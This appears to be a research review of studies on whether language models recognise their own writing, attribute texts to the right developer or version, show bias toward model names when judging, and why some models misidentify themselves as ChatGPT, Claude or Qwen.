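Independent experiments also support the idea that models judge authorship by quality. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had models write "security questions" meant to elicit answers that only the model itself would recognise. The models tended to claim the answer they rated best, and they tended to agree on which models gave the best answers.

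In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues asked 18 models which of two responses they had written and, separately, which was better. The models that most often preferred their own text also most often claimed it. Differences in preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the differences in recognition scores, depending on the kind of text. Models identified their own text almost perfectly when the rival was much weaker but did worse than chance against stronger rivals, presumably because they claimed the better text.

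The same cue can therefore lead to different answers in different tests. A model that has to pick its own text from a pair may choose the better one, but it may attribute that same text to GPT or Claude when it has to pick the author from a list of ten names.

### When the name comes first

If models associate certain names with quality, putting those names on a text should change how they rate it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested this by having ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts the three models had written, with no labels, correct labels and false labels. The label "Claude" raised a post's scores whichever model wrote it, and "Gemini" lowered them. Gemini scored posts up to 21 points higher when they were labeled "Claude", and Claude scored its own posts 28 points lower when they were labeled "Gemini". False labels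 shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) warns that such experiments, because they use real names, can't separate a model's preference for itself from its view of another model's reputation. This is a serious problem for Claude's results, since Claude might favour its own name for either reason. Gemini's results are easier to interpret because it favoured a rival's name over its own, which looks more like an effect of reputation.

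The ranking isn't fixed, though. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a Claude judge scored texts higher when the label named a rival, and a Gemini judge scored them lower. Both results reverse those of the 2025 study. The size of the effect also varied by document, and Claude's bonus for rivals was almost three times its average on a text about chess. The two studies used different texts and presumably different versions of the models, and either difference could explain the reversal.

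### A phrase credited to the wrong model

In *Know Thyself?*, the models didn't always cite reputation in their explanations. For one text, GPT-5 pointed to the pattern "not merely X but Y" and said that Claude often used it, but Gemini had written the text. When the researchers counted "not merely" in the 500-word texts, Gemini used it most and Claude used it much less.

GPT-5 had noticed a real feature of the text that could have helped it identify the author, but it associated the phrase with the wrong model. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 either invented the connection or never saw the phrase correctly attributed in training. The count covered only Sonnet 4, so GPT-5 may also have learned the association from an older version of Claude. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier finding that classifiers identify authors well when trained on labelled text.

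### Reluctance and over-claiming

The many "no" answers can also have causes unrelated to a model's ability to recognise its own text. In the yes-or-no task, GPT-5 explained that it leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea." This policy is reasonable because the question didn't say how many of the texts were GPT-5's own, and a text pasted into a chat could come from any person or model. With so many possible authors, "no" may be the best answer even for the model most likely to have written the text.

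A judge's tendency to answer "yes" is therefore separate from its ability to tell texts apart. In 2024, for example, GPT-4 rarely favoured "yes" but still tended to give it a higher probability for its own summaries than for other models'. Ackerman and Panickssery could make Llama 3 claim or deny writing almost any text by changing only its activations. Bai and colleagues scored only final answers, so they would have found no self-recognition in a judge that gave "yes" a slightly higher probability for its own texts but still answered "no".

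The scoring may also have added "no" answers. The researchers limited each judge's reply to 50 tokens and counted it as a "yes" only if it contained that word. Any reply that stopped before giving an answer would have counted as a "no".

Training could have caused the reluctance too. Bai and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise their own text, so that the models wouldn't seem conscious, but they offer no direct evidence of this. The reluctance could also be a side effect of training assistants not to state things they can't verify, since a model has no record of what it has written.

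Other models have the opposite habit of claiming too many texts as their own, which is just as uninformative. GLM misidentified itself as Claude, which may explain its false claims, but Gemini identified its family correctly and still claimed most of the long texts. Gemini wrote much longer explanations for long texts than for short ones, with more detail about vocabulary, structure and tone. The researchers suspect that its reasoning about short texts was too superficial. But longer reasoning did not make Gemini more accurate, and seems mainly to have changed its answer from "no" to "yes".

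### Are models incapable of recognising their own text?

Bai and colleagues argue that the failure reflects a fundamental limit of current models. Their main evidence is a second version of both tasks, in which they told the judge that one of the ten listed models had written the text. With this hint, accuracy in the naming task stayed around 10%, and most answers were still GPT or Claude. GPT-4.1's F1 in the yes-or-no task improved but remained low.

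The hint was a weak test of their claim. In the naming task, the original question already listed the ten models, so the hint added almost nothing. In the yes-or-no task the hint did add information, but a judge that used the list would have put its own chance of being the author at about one in ten, which is another reason to say "no". GPT-5 also may not have identified itself as the "gpt-5" on the list.

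St. Amand and colleagues argue that studies of self-recognition get different results because they test it differently. They ran 21 models on summaries, conversations, computer code and answers to sensitive questions. In their version of the yes-or-no test, they showed the judge the original request and told it that half of the responses were its own. Guessing would score 50%, as in their pairwise test.

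To reduce the influence of quality, they used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how accurate each judge would be against a rival with the same rating. The table gives their estimates for six of the models, all of which judged without written reasoning except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages cover all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting in this analysis.

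| Judge | Pairwise test | Individual test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 56.0% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% |
| Average | 59.9% | 54.0% |

In the individual test, 19 of the 23 models scored above 50%, but mostly by a few points. Both studies tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi K2. In the later study, GPT-4.1 showed some ability, while GPT-4.1 mini (51.7%) and Kimi K2 were close to chance. These results largely support the earlier finding that models do poorly when they see one text at a time, but they contradict the claim that all models fail. Some models also do much better when they have two texts to compare.

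The estimates may still overstate how well the models do. Arena ratings measure a model's overall quality, which may not match the quality of a particular summary or program. St. Amand and colleagues also didn't control for text length, which had accounted for much of Llama 3's apparent success at telling its own text from other models' text.

St. Amand and colleagues' training experiments are stronger evidence against a limit built into the models' design. Bai and colleagues call for new architectures, perhaps with a persistent memory, but St. Amand and colleagues improved some existing models with ordinary training on a small set of labelled examples. After training on conversational text, Qwen 3.0 30B improved by an average of 56 points in pairwise tests and 20 points in individual tests, counting only formats it hadn't trained on. Results varied, and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with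 published weights, got five points worse in the individual test. But it improved by 23 points in that test when the researchers trained it to claim Qwen's text as its own, so it could evidently learn to answer "mine" to a particular style, even another model's.

Some later models also did much better at part of the naming task without such training. In November 2026, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for at least 97.5% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even without a list of candidates. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still showed the old bias. They mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic and almost never recognised text from a less famous developer.

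## Can models tell apart texts from the same developer?

Models can only partly tell apart texts from the same developer. In November 2026 the best judges named the right developer for nearly every text by a Claude, GPT or Google model, but they almost never named the exact version of a recent model, and usually named an older one from the same company instead. One likely reason is that they were trained on little text published under the newer names, so their mistakes don't prove that the versions write alike.

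### Naming the authors of 2,542 texts

Most of this evidence comes from the experiment in which Desai and colleagues asked five models who had written a text, without giving them a list of candidates. The writers were 34 models from 11 developers. The oldest was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, from September 2024, and the newest was MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from October 2026.

Each writer produced up to 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds. The stories answered prompts from *StoryScope*. For each news article, the writer received the topic and length of a real article from October 2026 and wrote its own version. For each op-ed, the writer received a brief with the topic, the question at issue and the length. All the writers worked from the same prompts, so a judge couldn't identify the author from the subject. After a few refusals, there were 2,542 texts, with a median length of about 2,000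 words for stories, 1,000 for op-eds and 900 for news.

Two of the judges, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, came from Anthropic. The other three were GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Every judge except Fable 5.2 was also one of the writers. Each judge read one text at a time, listed the features it noticed, and named the developer, family and version as precisely as it could. The first three columns of scores cover all the texts, and the last covers only the 973 texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

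| Judge | Developer | Family | Exact version | Developer, three largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 28.7% |

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon, which have the top three scores in the last column, must have been able to tell the three companies' texts apart. Their scores are too high to come from a habit of naming famous companies. Google's models wrote 374 of the 973 texts, so a judge that always answered "Google" would have scored 38%. One that always answered "Anthropic", or always "OpenAI", would have scored 31%.

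DeepSeek scored slightly worse than a judge that gave the same answer every time. It never named Google, and it often confused OpenAI with Anthropic. Sol could partly tell the companies apart, but it favoured its own developer, OpenAI. It named the right company for 82.7% of OpenAI's texts, 68.2% of Anthropic's and 32.1% of Google's.

Despite the high scores in the last column, a user can't rely on the answer "Anthropic". Fable 5.2 was right 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. Most of these errors were texts by smaller developers' models, such as Kimi, GLM, Grok and MiniMax, that it credited to Claude or GPT. The error rate depends on the mix of writers, and in this experiment 21 of the 34 came from the eight smaller developers. If a user already knew that a text came from one of the three largest developers, Fable 5.2's answer would be almost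 certain to be right.

The texts were also long compared with most chatbot answers. Among texts from the three largest developers, Argon named the right company for 94.7% of those with 500 to 999 words and about 99% of longer ones. Opus 5.5 stayed near 98% at every length. Fable 5.2 made two mistakes, on texts of 521 and 525 words. Only 29 of the 973 texts had fewer than 500 words, too few to show how well the judges would do with a single paragraph.

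### An older name for a newer model

Fable 5.2 was much less accurate about the version than about the developer. When it named the right developer, it also named the right model family about 68% of the time, but the exact version only about 18% of the time. For Opus 5.5, the figures were about 64% and 12%. Desai and colleagues found that the three best judges usually named an older model from the right developer instead of the correct model.

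The judges' success depended strongly on when the model that wrote the text was released. The middle row of this table is an estimate from the paper's totals.

| Writer's release | Number of writers | Fable 5.2 named the exact version | Opus 5.5 named the exact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2025 | 3 | 64% | About half |
| Second half of 2025 | 7 | About 24% | Under 10% |
| 2026 | 24 | 1 of 1,792 texts | Never |

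Text under a version's name appears only after that version is released, so only later models can learn from it. By the time one of those models can be used as a judge, several newer versions may have come out. If a judge can recognize Claude's style but had no text about Claude Opus 5.5 in its training data, the best answer it can give is probably an earlier Claude.

Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, which explains many of its failures. Of the 24 writer models released in 2026, 16 came out in June or later, so Fable 5.2 could have learned little or nothing about them in pretraining. But the other eight came out between January and April, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February and GPT-5.4 in March, and Fable 5.2 named the exact version for at most one of their nearly 600 texts.

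The judge therefore probably needs a good deal of text labelled with a name before it can use that name. Such text builds up over months or years, so it isn't enough for the name to exist before the training data end. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that models identified human authors who had published a lot far more often than others.

Older models may also be easier to identify because they write differently from newer ones. The comparison of texts about health misinformation described earlier found a clear difference in style between models from 2024 and most of those from 2026. An older style would leave a judge with fewer plausible candidates. The experiment can't separate this effect from the judge's familiarity with the model's name.

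The results also don't show whether a judge would confuse two older Claude versions whose names it knew well, because all four Claude models and all four GPT models came out in 2026. The three writers from before mid-2025 were Qwen2.5 72B, Cohere's Command A and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could test this by having a judge compare texts by several versions that came out long before the judge's training data ended.

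The judges had to report their confidence in the whole answer, including the version, and this confidence gave little warning of these mistakes. Fable 5.2 reported at least 40% confidence for 775 of the 973 texts from the three largest developers. But it named the exact version correctly for at most 151 of them, because all but two of the models that wrote the texts came out in 2026. Its confidence was too high for the version, but much too low if read as applying only to the company.

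### "Which model wrote this?" and "did you write this?"

No judge was asked whether it had written a text itself. Opus 5.5 wrote 74 of the texts and never answered "Claude Opus 5.5", but that isn't the same as denying that it wrote them. It could in principle answer "Claude Opus 4.5" when asked which model wrote a text and "yes" when asked whether it wrote the text itself. The two questions therefore need separate tests, and *Know Thyself?* tests them separately.

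The experiment does allow an indirect check. If a judge were especially familiar with its own writing, it might attribute its own texts to its developer more reliably than it does texts by sibling models (other models from the same company). The next table compares the two.

| Judge | Own texts credited to own developer | Siblings' texts credited to own developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 99.6% |
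| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.7% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and Sol did worse on their own texts than on texts from their developers' other models. Argon attributed 94.7% of Google texts, including its own, to Google, a lower score than it got for either of the other two companies. The test included no texts by Fable 5.2, which attributed 99.3% of the other Claude models' texts to Anthropic.

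All five judges, including those from other companies, attributed fewer texts to Anthropic when Opus 5.5 wrote them than when any other Claude model did. Fable 5.2 still attributed 97.3% of Opus 5.5's texts to Anthropic, but Sol attributed only 48.6%. Opus 5.5 apparently writes a little less like the Claude style the judges recognize, so it would be wrong to conclude that models are particularly bad at identifying their own writing.

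OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Opus 5.5, Sol and DeepSeek all recognised GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as OpenAI models less often than they recognised GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model may move away from its developer's earlier style, and a judge released at about the same time would have had little chance to learn the new style, even if the judge is the new model.

These figures also show that naming the right developer is a poor substitute for self-recognition. If the answer "Anthropic" counted as "I wrote this", Opus 5.5 would seem to recognise 84% of its own texts, but it would also misidentify 224 of the 225 texts by other Anthropic models as its own. A score based only on its own texts would look good even though the model had not shown that it could tell them apart from the others.

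Some earlier experiments tested whether models could tell their own text from text by another model from the same developer. In the individual test with news summaries from 2024, GPT-4 scored lowest against GPT-3.5, but by less than 0.02 on one of the two sets of articles, so this is weak evidence that text from the same developer is harder to tell apart. In G.'s test, Llama's chat model labeled its base model's summaries as its own about as often as it did the summaries it had written.

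### How the judges describe GPT, Claude and Gemini

The judges had to explain every answer, so Desai and colleagues could also collect the features that each judge associated with each developer. They grouped similar observations and kept a feature only if, in at least one kind of text, the judge cited it for at least 25% of a developer's texts. That rate also had to be at least 15 percentage points higher than the rate for any other developer, and at least 1.5 times as high. A feature that a judge cited for 40% of Claude's news articles and 30% of GPT's would not count.

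The table lists features that passed this test for Opus 5.5 or Argon, along with the punctuation habits that the three best judges all mentioned.

| | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Aphorisms, short and sparse dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Recurring motifs, quiet endings, a return to the opening | Stacked adjectives, clusters of sensory detail |
| News | Notes gaps in the evidence, hedges, avoids invented details | Polished quotations from several sides, often one at the end | Common default names for invented people, dramatic adjectives |
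| Op-eds | Aphorisms, hedged claims, balanced contrasts | Accurate real-world detail, fair treatment of the other side | Stock idioms, clichés and intensifiers |
| Punctuation | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list | Spaces around dashes | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

The news articles show how these habits might help. A model given only a topic and a length has no interviews to quote. According to the judges, GPT tends to leave out interviews and say so, while Gemini invents named sources and quotations. Claude's speakers are often unnamed or identified only by role, and their quotes are polished. A reader could guess the developer from these choices without noticing any favourite words.

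The agreement between the judges is moderately good evidence that the habits are real. Opus 5.5 and Argon, which come from different companies, described GPT's and Gemini's writing in largely the same way. But they often picked out different features of Claude's writing, and Fable 5.2 picked out most of both sets. That may be one reason Fable 5.2 made fewer mistakes, although it may just be better at analyzing text in general.

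The profiles are weaker evidence about how the judges reached their answers. Desai and colleagues built each company's profile only from texts that the judge had attributed to the right company, so the profiles leave out cases where the same reasoning led to a wrong answer. A judge might also settle on "Gemini" first and then look for features that people commonly associate with Gemini. In *Know Thyself?*, after all, GPT-5 confidently credited Claude with a phrase that Gemini had used more.

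Punctuation clues are particularly easy to lose, since a publisher's software can straighten quotation marks or remove the spaces around a dash. But the judges could probably succeed without them. Fable 5.2 and Argon cited punctuation more than twice as often as Opus 5.5 did, yet Opus 5.5 was slightly better than Argon at naming the company.

The profiles describe what a company's models have in common. A judge may recognize a text as Claude's by its dry wit or the spaces around its dashes, but it can't use those habits to tell whether Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 5 wrote it. A model that used them to find its own text would also claim text by the company's other models. To identify a version, a judge needs to know what changed from one release to the next.

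### Can other methods identify the version?

Versions differ enough for some software to tell them apart. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* describes an earlier system, LLMmap, that identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges with the model, using questions its designers wrote for the purpose. Identifying the version that wrote a finished op-ed is much harder, because the judge has only the text and can't ask the questions that two versions would answer most differently.

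Models from the same developer are harder for software to distinguish when it has only their ordinary answers. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers that could nearly always tell five companies' chat systems apart but often confused four sizes of Qwen2.5. Unfamiliar names can't explain this drop in accuracy, because the training data included labelled examples from every size, so similarity between the models must explain at least part of it.

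However, four sizes from one generation may resemble each other more than successive versions do. Developers often change the training data and methods between releases, so GPT-6 Astra may differ from GPT-5.4 in ways that a large Qwen2.5 model doesn't differ from a small one. The November 2026 results therefore most likely have two causes. Models from the same developer share habits that make them hard to tell apart, and the judges lack labelled text from the newest ones. The second cause alone would keep Opus 5.5 from naming a model it had never read about.

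Opus 5.5 never named the right version for any of the Claude models in the test, which suggests that the right names were hardly ever among its candidate answers. If all the names had been candidates and the only problem was that the texts were similar, it would sometimes have picked the right one by chance, about 25% of the time with four equally likely Claude models.

### Finding a passage that another model changed

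Researchers can also test for differences between models by mixing their writing in a single text. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues presented a test of this kind, inspired by the mirror test for animals, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, at a 2025 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In the animal test, researchers mark an animal's body and watch whether it uses a mirror to investigate the mark. In the version for models, one model writes a story, a second rewrites a small part of it, and the first has to identify the part that changed.

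The researchers used six leading models and 36,000 stories. The models found the altered part more often than chance, but their accuracy varied greatly from one pair of models to another, and some edits were much easier to find than others. One model could be good at finding a second model's edits while the second was worse at finding the first's.

If only the size of the difference between two models' styles mattered, each model should find the other's edits equally often, because that difference is the same whichever model does the judging. The asymmetry suggests that other factors matter too. Some models may be better at the task, or may make edits that stand out more. A model whose own style varies a lot could also have more trouble noticing another model's sentence in its story.

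Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and models had the most trouble with changes near the beginning or the end. Changes in the middle may be easier to detect because the model's own prose is on both sides, which makes a different voice stand out. If so, the model may be comparing parts of the story with each other rather than with any knowledge of how it usually writes. A careful reader who didn't know who wrote the story could do the same. The model might also detect that a new sentence doesn't fit the plot.

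The study's abstract reports no comparison between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different developers, so it doesn't show whether edits by a model from the same developer are harder to find. The study's design would suit that question well, because the judge wouldn't need to know any model's name. Researchers could have Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the same passage in a story by Claude Opus 5.5, and see which change Opus 5.5 finds more easily. They would also need a third model to look for the same changes, to check whether Opus 5.5 had any advantage as the author.

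The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that models tend to answer "yes" when researchers ask whether they detected an alteration. Asking a model to locate the change also avoids this problem, because a "yes" doesn't identify the altered passage. The benchmark instead alters a model's answer without telling it and observes whether the model reacts. The damage might be obvious from the content alone, so success wouldn't show that a model can distinguish its own style from that of another model from the same developer.

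## Why do some models say that they are ChatGPT or Claude?

Models sometimes wrongly say they are ChatGPT or Claude because they learned from a lot of text in which AI assistants go by those names. Training a model on a rival model's answers makes this mistake more likely, but it can also happen without such training. In a 2026 survey of 190 models, about 60% gave a wrong name at least once when asked who they were, though most of those did so rarely.

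### Early cases

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost any model that had learned to act as an assistant would say that OpenAI had made it. Some developers trained open models on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which could include its name. Few other chat assistants appeared in text from that period, so a model that hadn't learned its own name had seen few others it could give. Models kept making this mistake after rival assistants became well known. DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, told some of its first users that it was ChatGPT.

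*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to accept that OpenAI had developed it and gave a user a link to OpenAI's developer site. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed widely used training data. Google's Bard said in Chinese that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it, and didn't change its answer when the user switched to English.

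The team then tested 27 models with up to 77 questions each. They wrote questions in Chinese for models from English-speaking countries and in English for Chinese models, because a developer might have trained its model to give the right name in only one language. They stopped questioning a model as soon as it gave a confused answer, which seven of the 27 (26%) did. Spark wasn't one of them, so iFlytek had apparently fixed the problem by then.

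The 26% reported by Li and colleagues includes false claims about a model's abilities, background or links to a company, as well as wrong names. About 63% of the confused answers named the wrong creator, while almost none gave the wrong name for the model.

### Were the confused models copies?

Li and colleagues also tested whether the confused models were copies of the models they had named. They gave both the same questions and measured how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech appeared in the answers. They then calculated the distance between each pair of models:

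d = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' figures for one part of speech, and the sum covers all parts of speech. Two sizes of OpenAI's older GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, while the confused models differed much more from the models they had named. Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models were separate from the ones they named and had hallucinated, or made up, their wrong answers.

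The first conclusion is plausible, because a company secretly selling access to ChatGPT would have produced answers much like ChatGPT's. The second doesn't follow, because a model trained on ChatGPT's answers could still use parts of speech in different proportions. The test therefore can't rule out distillation. Calling the answer a hallucination also doesn't explain why the model made up that name and not another.

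The measure's results also depended on which set of questions was used. DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked similar on one set and quite different on another.

### Two surveys from 2026

Two surveys in 2026 covered many more models. In the smaller one, 102 models each received 56 requests in English and Chinese, including greetings such as "hi". Of these models, 38 identified themselves as another company's model at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers, Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) in 39% and DeepSeek V3 in 16%.

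The larger survey asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages. Each model answered each question five times in each language, giving 320 answers per model. Another language model then extracted the name from each answer. A name counted as wrong only if it belonged to a different model family, so GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 would not have counted as an error.

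The share of models that gave a wrong name at least once was 37% in the smaller survey and about 60% in the larger one. This doesn't mean that the problem was getting worse, because the larger survey gave each model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gives a wrong name with probability r, its chance of doing so at least once in n answers is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

When r is 0.3%, that chance is about 15% for 56 answers and 62% for 320. The larger survey also used six more languages, and there were more mistakes in some of them than in English.

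How often a model makes the mistake is more informative than whether it ever does. In the larger survey, the median model gave a wrong name in at most three of its 320 answers (less than 1%), but some models did so very often, which raised the overall rate to about 8%.

### Stable names and scattered names

When some models misidentified themselves, they nearly always gave the same wrong name. For Kimi K2.5 and two releases of Kimi K2, that name was Claude about 95–100% of the time. The chat versions of OLMo, a family of open models, were similarly consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT.

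Other models gave many different names. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong in 88% of its answers, but it gave more than a dozen names, and the most common one made up less than half of its mistakes. A model that keeps giving the same wrong name has probably learned to associate itself with that name, while a model that gives a dozen names probably hasn't learned any of them well and produces a plausible one each time.

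The researchers also asked leading questions such as "Are you Claude?", using ten real names and three invented ones. Models most often said yes to Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama, so the models weren't just agreeing with any name they were given. Fame can't fully explain the pattern either, since Meta's Llama is also well known.

A model could acquire a wrong name in at least four ways:

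- Its developer may have trained it on another model's answers.
- Its pretraining text may include other assistants' conversations.
- It may have learned to be an assistant without learning its own name, and so use the most famous one.
- The company that runs the model may have added hidden instructions or sent the question to another model.

Users disagree about the cause too. Li and colleagues asked 208 people why models confuse their identities. About 36% blamed incorrect information in the training data, 34% blamed errors in the model's design or operation, and 30% suspected plagiarism.

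### Training on answers with the names removed

It is hard to separate these causes by questioning a finished model, but researchers can train their own models and control the training data. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes such an experiment. The researchers had several teacher models answer about 1,000 everyday questions, then removed every question or answer that mentioned AI or named a model or its developer. They trained other models, called students, on the remaining data. As a control, they also trained students on human-written answers to the same questions.

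The students answered 22 questions about identity, each asked eight times. The table shows how often OLMo-3-32B, a base model, claimed to belong to the teacher's family.

| Teacher | Name claimed | Before this training | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

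The first column of percentages shows the effect of pretraining. Before OLMo was trained as an assistant, it already called itself GPT in a quarter of its answers. Its pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek only 65,831 times.

Training on the human answers raised the GPT figure by 20 points, although no AI had written them. OLMo became more likely to claim the name of any AI model, and GPT's share of those claims rose from 51% to 73%. This is good evidence that a model can acquire the name by default. OLMo learned to answer questions helpfully, and its pretraining had already linked that role with ChatGPT.

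Training on GPT-4o's answers instead of human ones raised the GPT figure by another 25 points, and training on Sonnet 4's raised the Claude figure by 50. A developer that trains on a rival's answers therefore can't prevent the mistake just by deleting the rival's name.

Most of the effect seems to have come from the writing style. The researchers selected three post-trained students that had changed a lot after training on Sonnet 4's answers. They rewrote those answers in crude "caveman" English, removed the formatting, and repeated the training. The effect nearly disappeared in two students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, it fell from 66 points to 28, so that model must also have responded to the content.

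The researchers suggest that base models learn in pretraining which assistants write in which style. Training on Claude's answers makes the student model write like Claude, which leads it to call itself Claude too. Results from other base models support this explanation. Of the nine tested, all but Pythia called themselves GPT much more often after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Pythia's pretraining data predates ChatGPT. Only newer base models called themselves Claude more often after training on Claude's answers, and their pretraining data presumably included more text by and about Claude.

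A model also needs to link style to name to attribute other models' texts, and the students made the same kind of mistake as the judges in attribution tests. The students usually gave the name of an older, better-known version from the teacher's family. One student trained on Sonnet 4's answers said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The effect varied between models. Training OLMo on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5.5 hardly made it call itself by those models' names. Among the post-trained students, Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude in 0.6% of its answers before the experiment, 4.0% after training on human answers and 40.3% after training on Sonnet 4's, while Nvidia's Nemotron models barely changed. The researchers ran each version of the experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the largest ones are unlikely to be.

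### Why would Claude call itself Qwen?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. People soon began asking it in Chinese which model it was, and it sometimes said that it was Alibaba's Qwen (Gjorgjievski, 2026, *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*). A commentator posted a screenshot on X and claimed that Anthropic had distilled Qwen. Within a day, the claim had spread to Hacker News, Reddit and a large Chinese developer forum.

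The wider pattern makes distillation an unlikely explanation. In the survey of 190 models, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in reply to another. Distillation would explain all this only if Anthropic had trained its models on the outputs of three rivals and the effects showed up mainly in one language.

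A simpler explanation is that assistants introducing themselves in Chinese web text are more likely to be Qwen or DeepSeek than those in English web text. A question in Chinese could therefore make Claude more likely to give those names, especially if Anthropic did most of its identity training in English. Qwen2.5, by contrast, never gave a wrong name in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Across all the models, mistakes were least common in English and most common in Japanese.

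Some wrong names seem to date from a particular period. A model from the French company Mistral said in Japanese that people called it "Bing", a name Microsoft used for its chat assistant in 2023. The model more likely picked up the name from old web text than from recent training on the outputs of Microsoft's assistant.

Gjorgjievski thinks a combination of web data and sensitivity to wording probably caused Opus 4.8's mistake, but adds that some requests may not have gone to Claude. People often use models through intermediaries, and a dishonest one could advertise Claude but send requests to a cheaper model.

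An intermediary can also change the name a model gives without replacing the model, by adding hidden instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant named Qwen." In one experiment with Kimi and six other models, the instruction "You are Kimi" made all six others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, give that name in ten out of ten runs.

The survey of 190 models checked for hidden instructions by sending each provider the single word "hi" and counting the tokens the model received. A count above about ten suggested that the provider had added its own text. The researchers dropped 58 of 238 models available through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, because they could find no provider that passed. They ran another ten open models themselves.

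Counting tokens can't reveal whether a provider has swapped one model for another, so the researchers also tested the same Claude models through several providers. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names about as often through Anthropic's own service as through OpenRouter or Amazon, so a dishonest intermediary can't have caused the problem. Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service, for unknown reasons. The way a provider runs a model may therefore affect how often the mistake occurs.

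### Kimi K3 in July 2026

It is harder to explain why the Kimi models misidentify themselves without distillation, because the wrong name they give is nearly always Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that people on social media noticed in January 2026 that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, and treats this as a sign that Moonshot had trained the model on data from Anthropic. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale.

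Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, made the same mistake. On 17 July, researchers asked it who it was ten times, with no other instructions. It answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *On Kimi K3* that it claimed to be Claude "not usually, but sometimes."

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 at about the same time, along with other models for comparison. He collected 48 answers each from a Qwen model and a GPT model, and none claimed to be Claude. The true rate for each is therefore probably below about 6%, so not every recent model makes this mistake when asked such questions. However, a single phrasing of the question produced most of K3's claims to be Claude, so a short test could produce many wrong names or almost none, depending on whether it included that phrasing.

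Greenblatt also wrote the beginning of K3's reply and let the model continue. K3 then sometimes gave names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", the format that developers use to request a specific release of Claude. Real Claude models never described themselves this way in his tests, so K3 probably didn't learn these names from Claude's answers to questions about itself. It could have learned them from public code and documentation, or from records that stored the exact version beside each of Claude's replies. Only the records would point to distillation.

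In K3's written reasoning, reminders not to name the wrong creator mentioned OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. Moonshot may have trained K3 specifically not to call itself ChatGPT, since that mistake was already well known. If so, K3 may have called itself ChatGPT more often than Claude before that training, which makes its current tendency to say Claude weaker evidence about whose answers it learned from.

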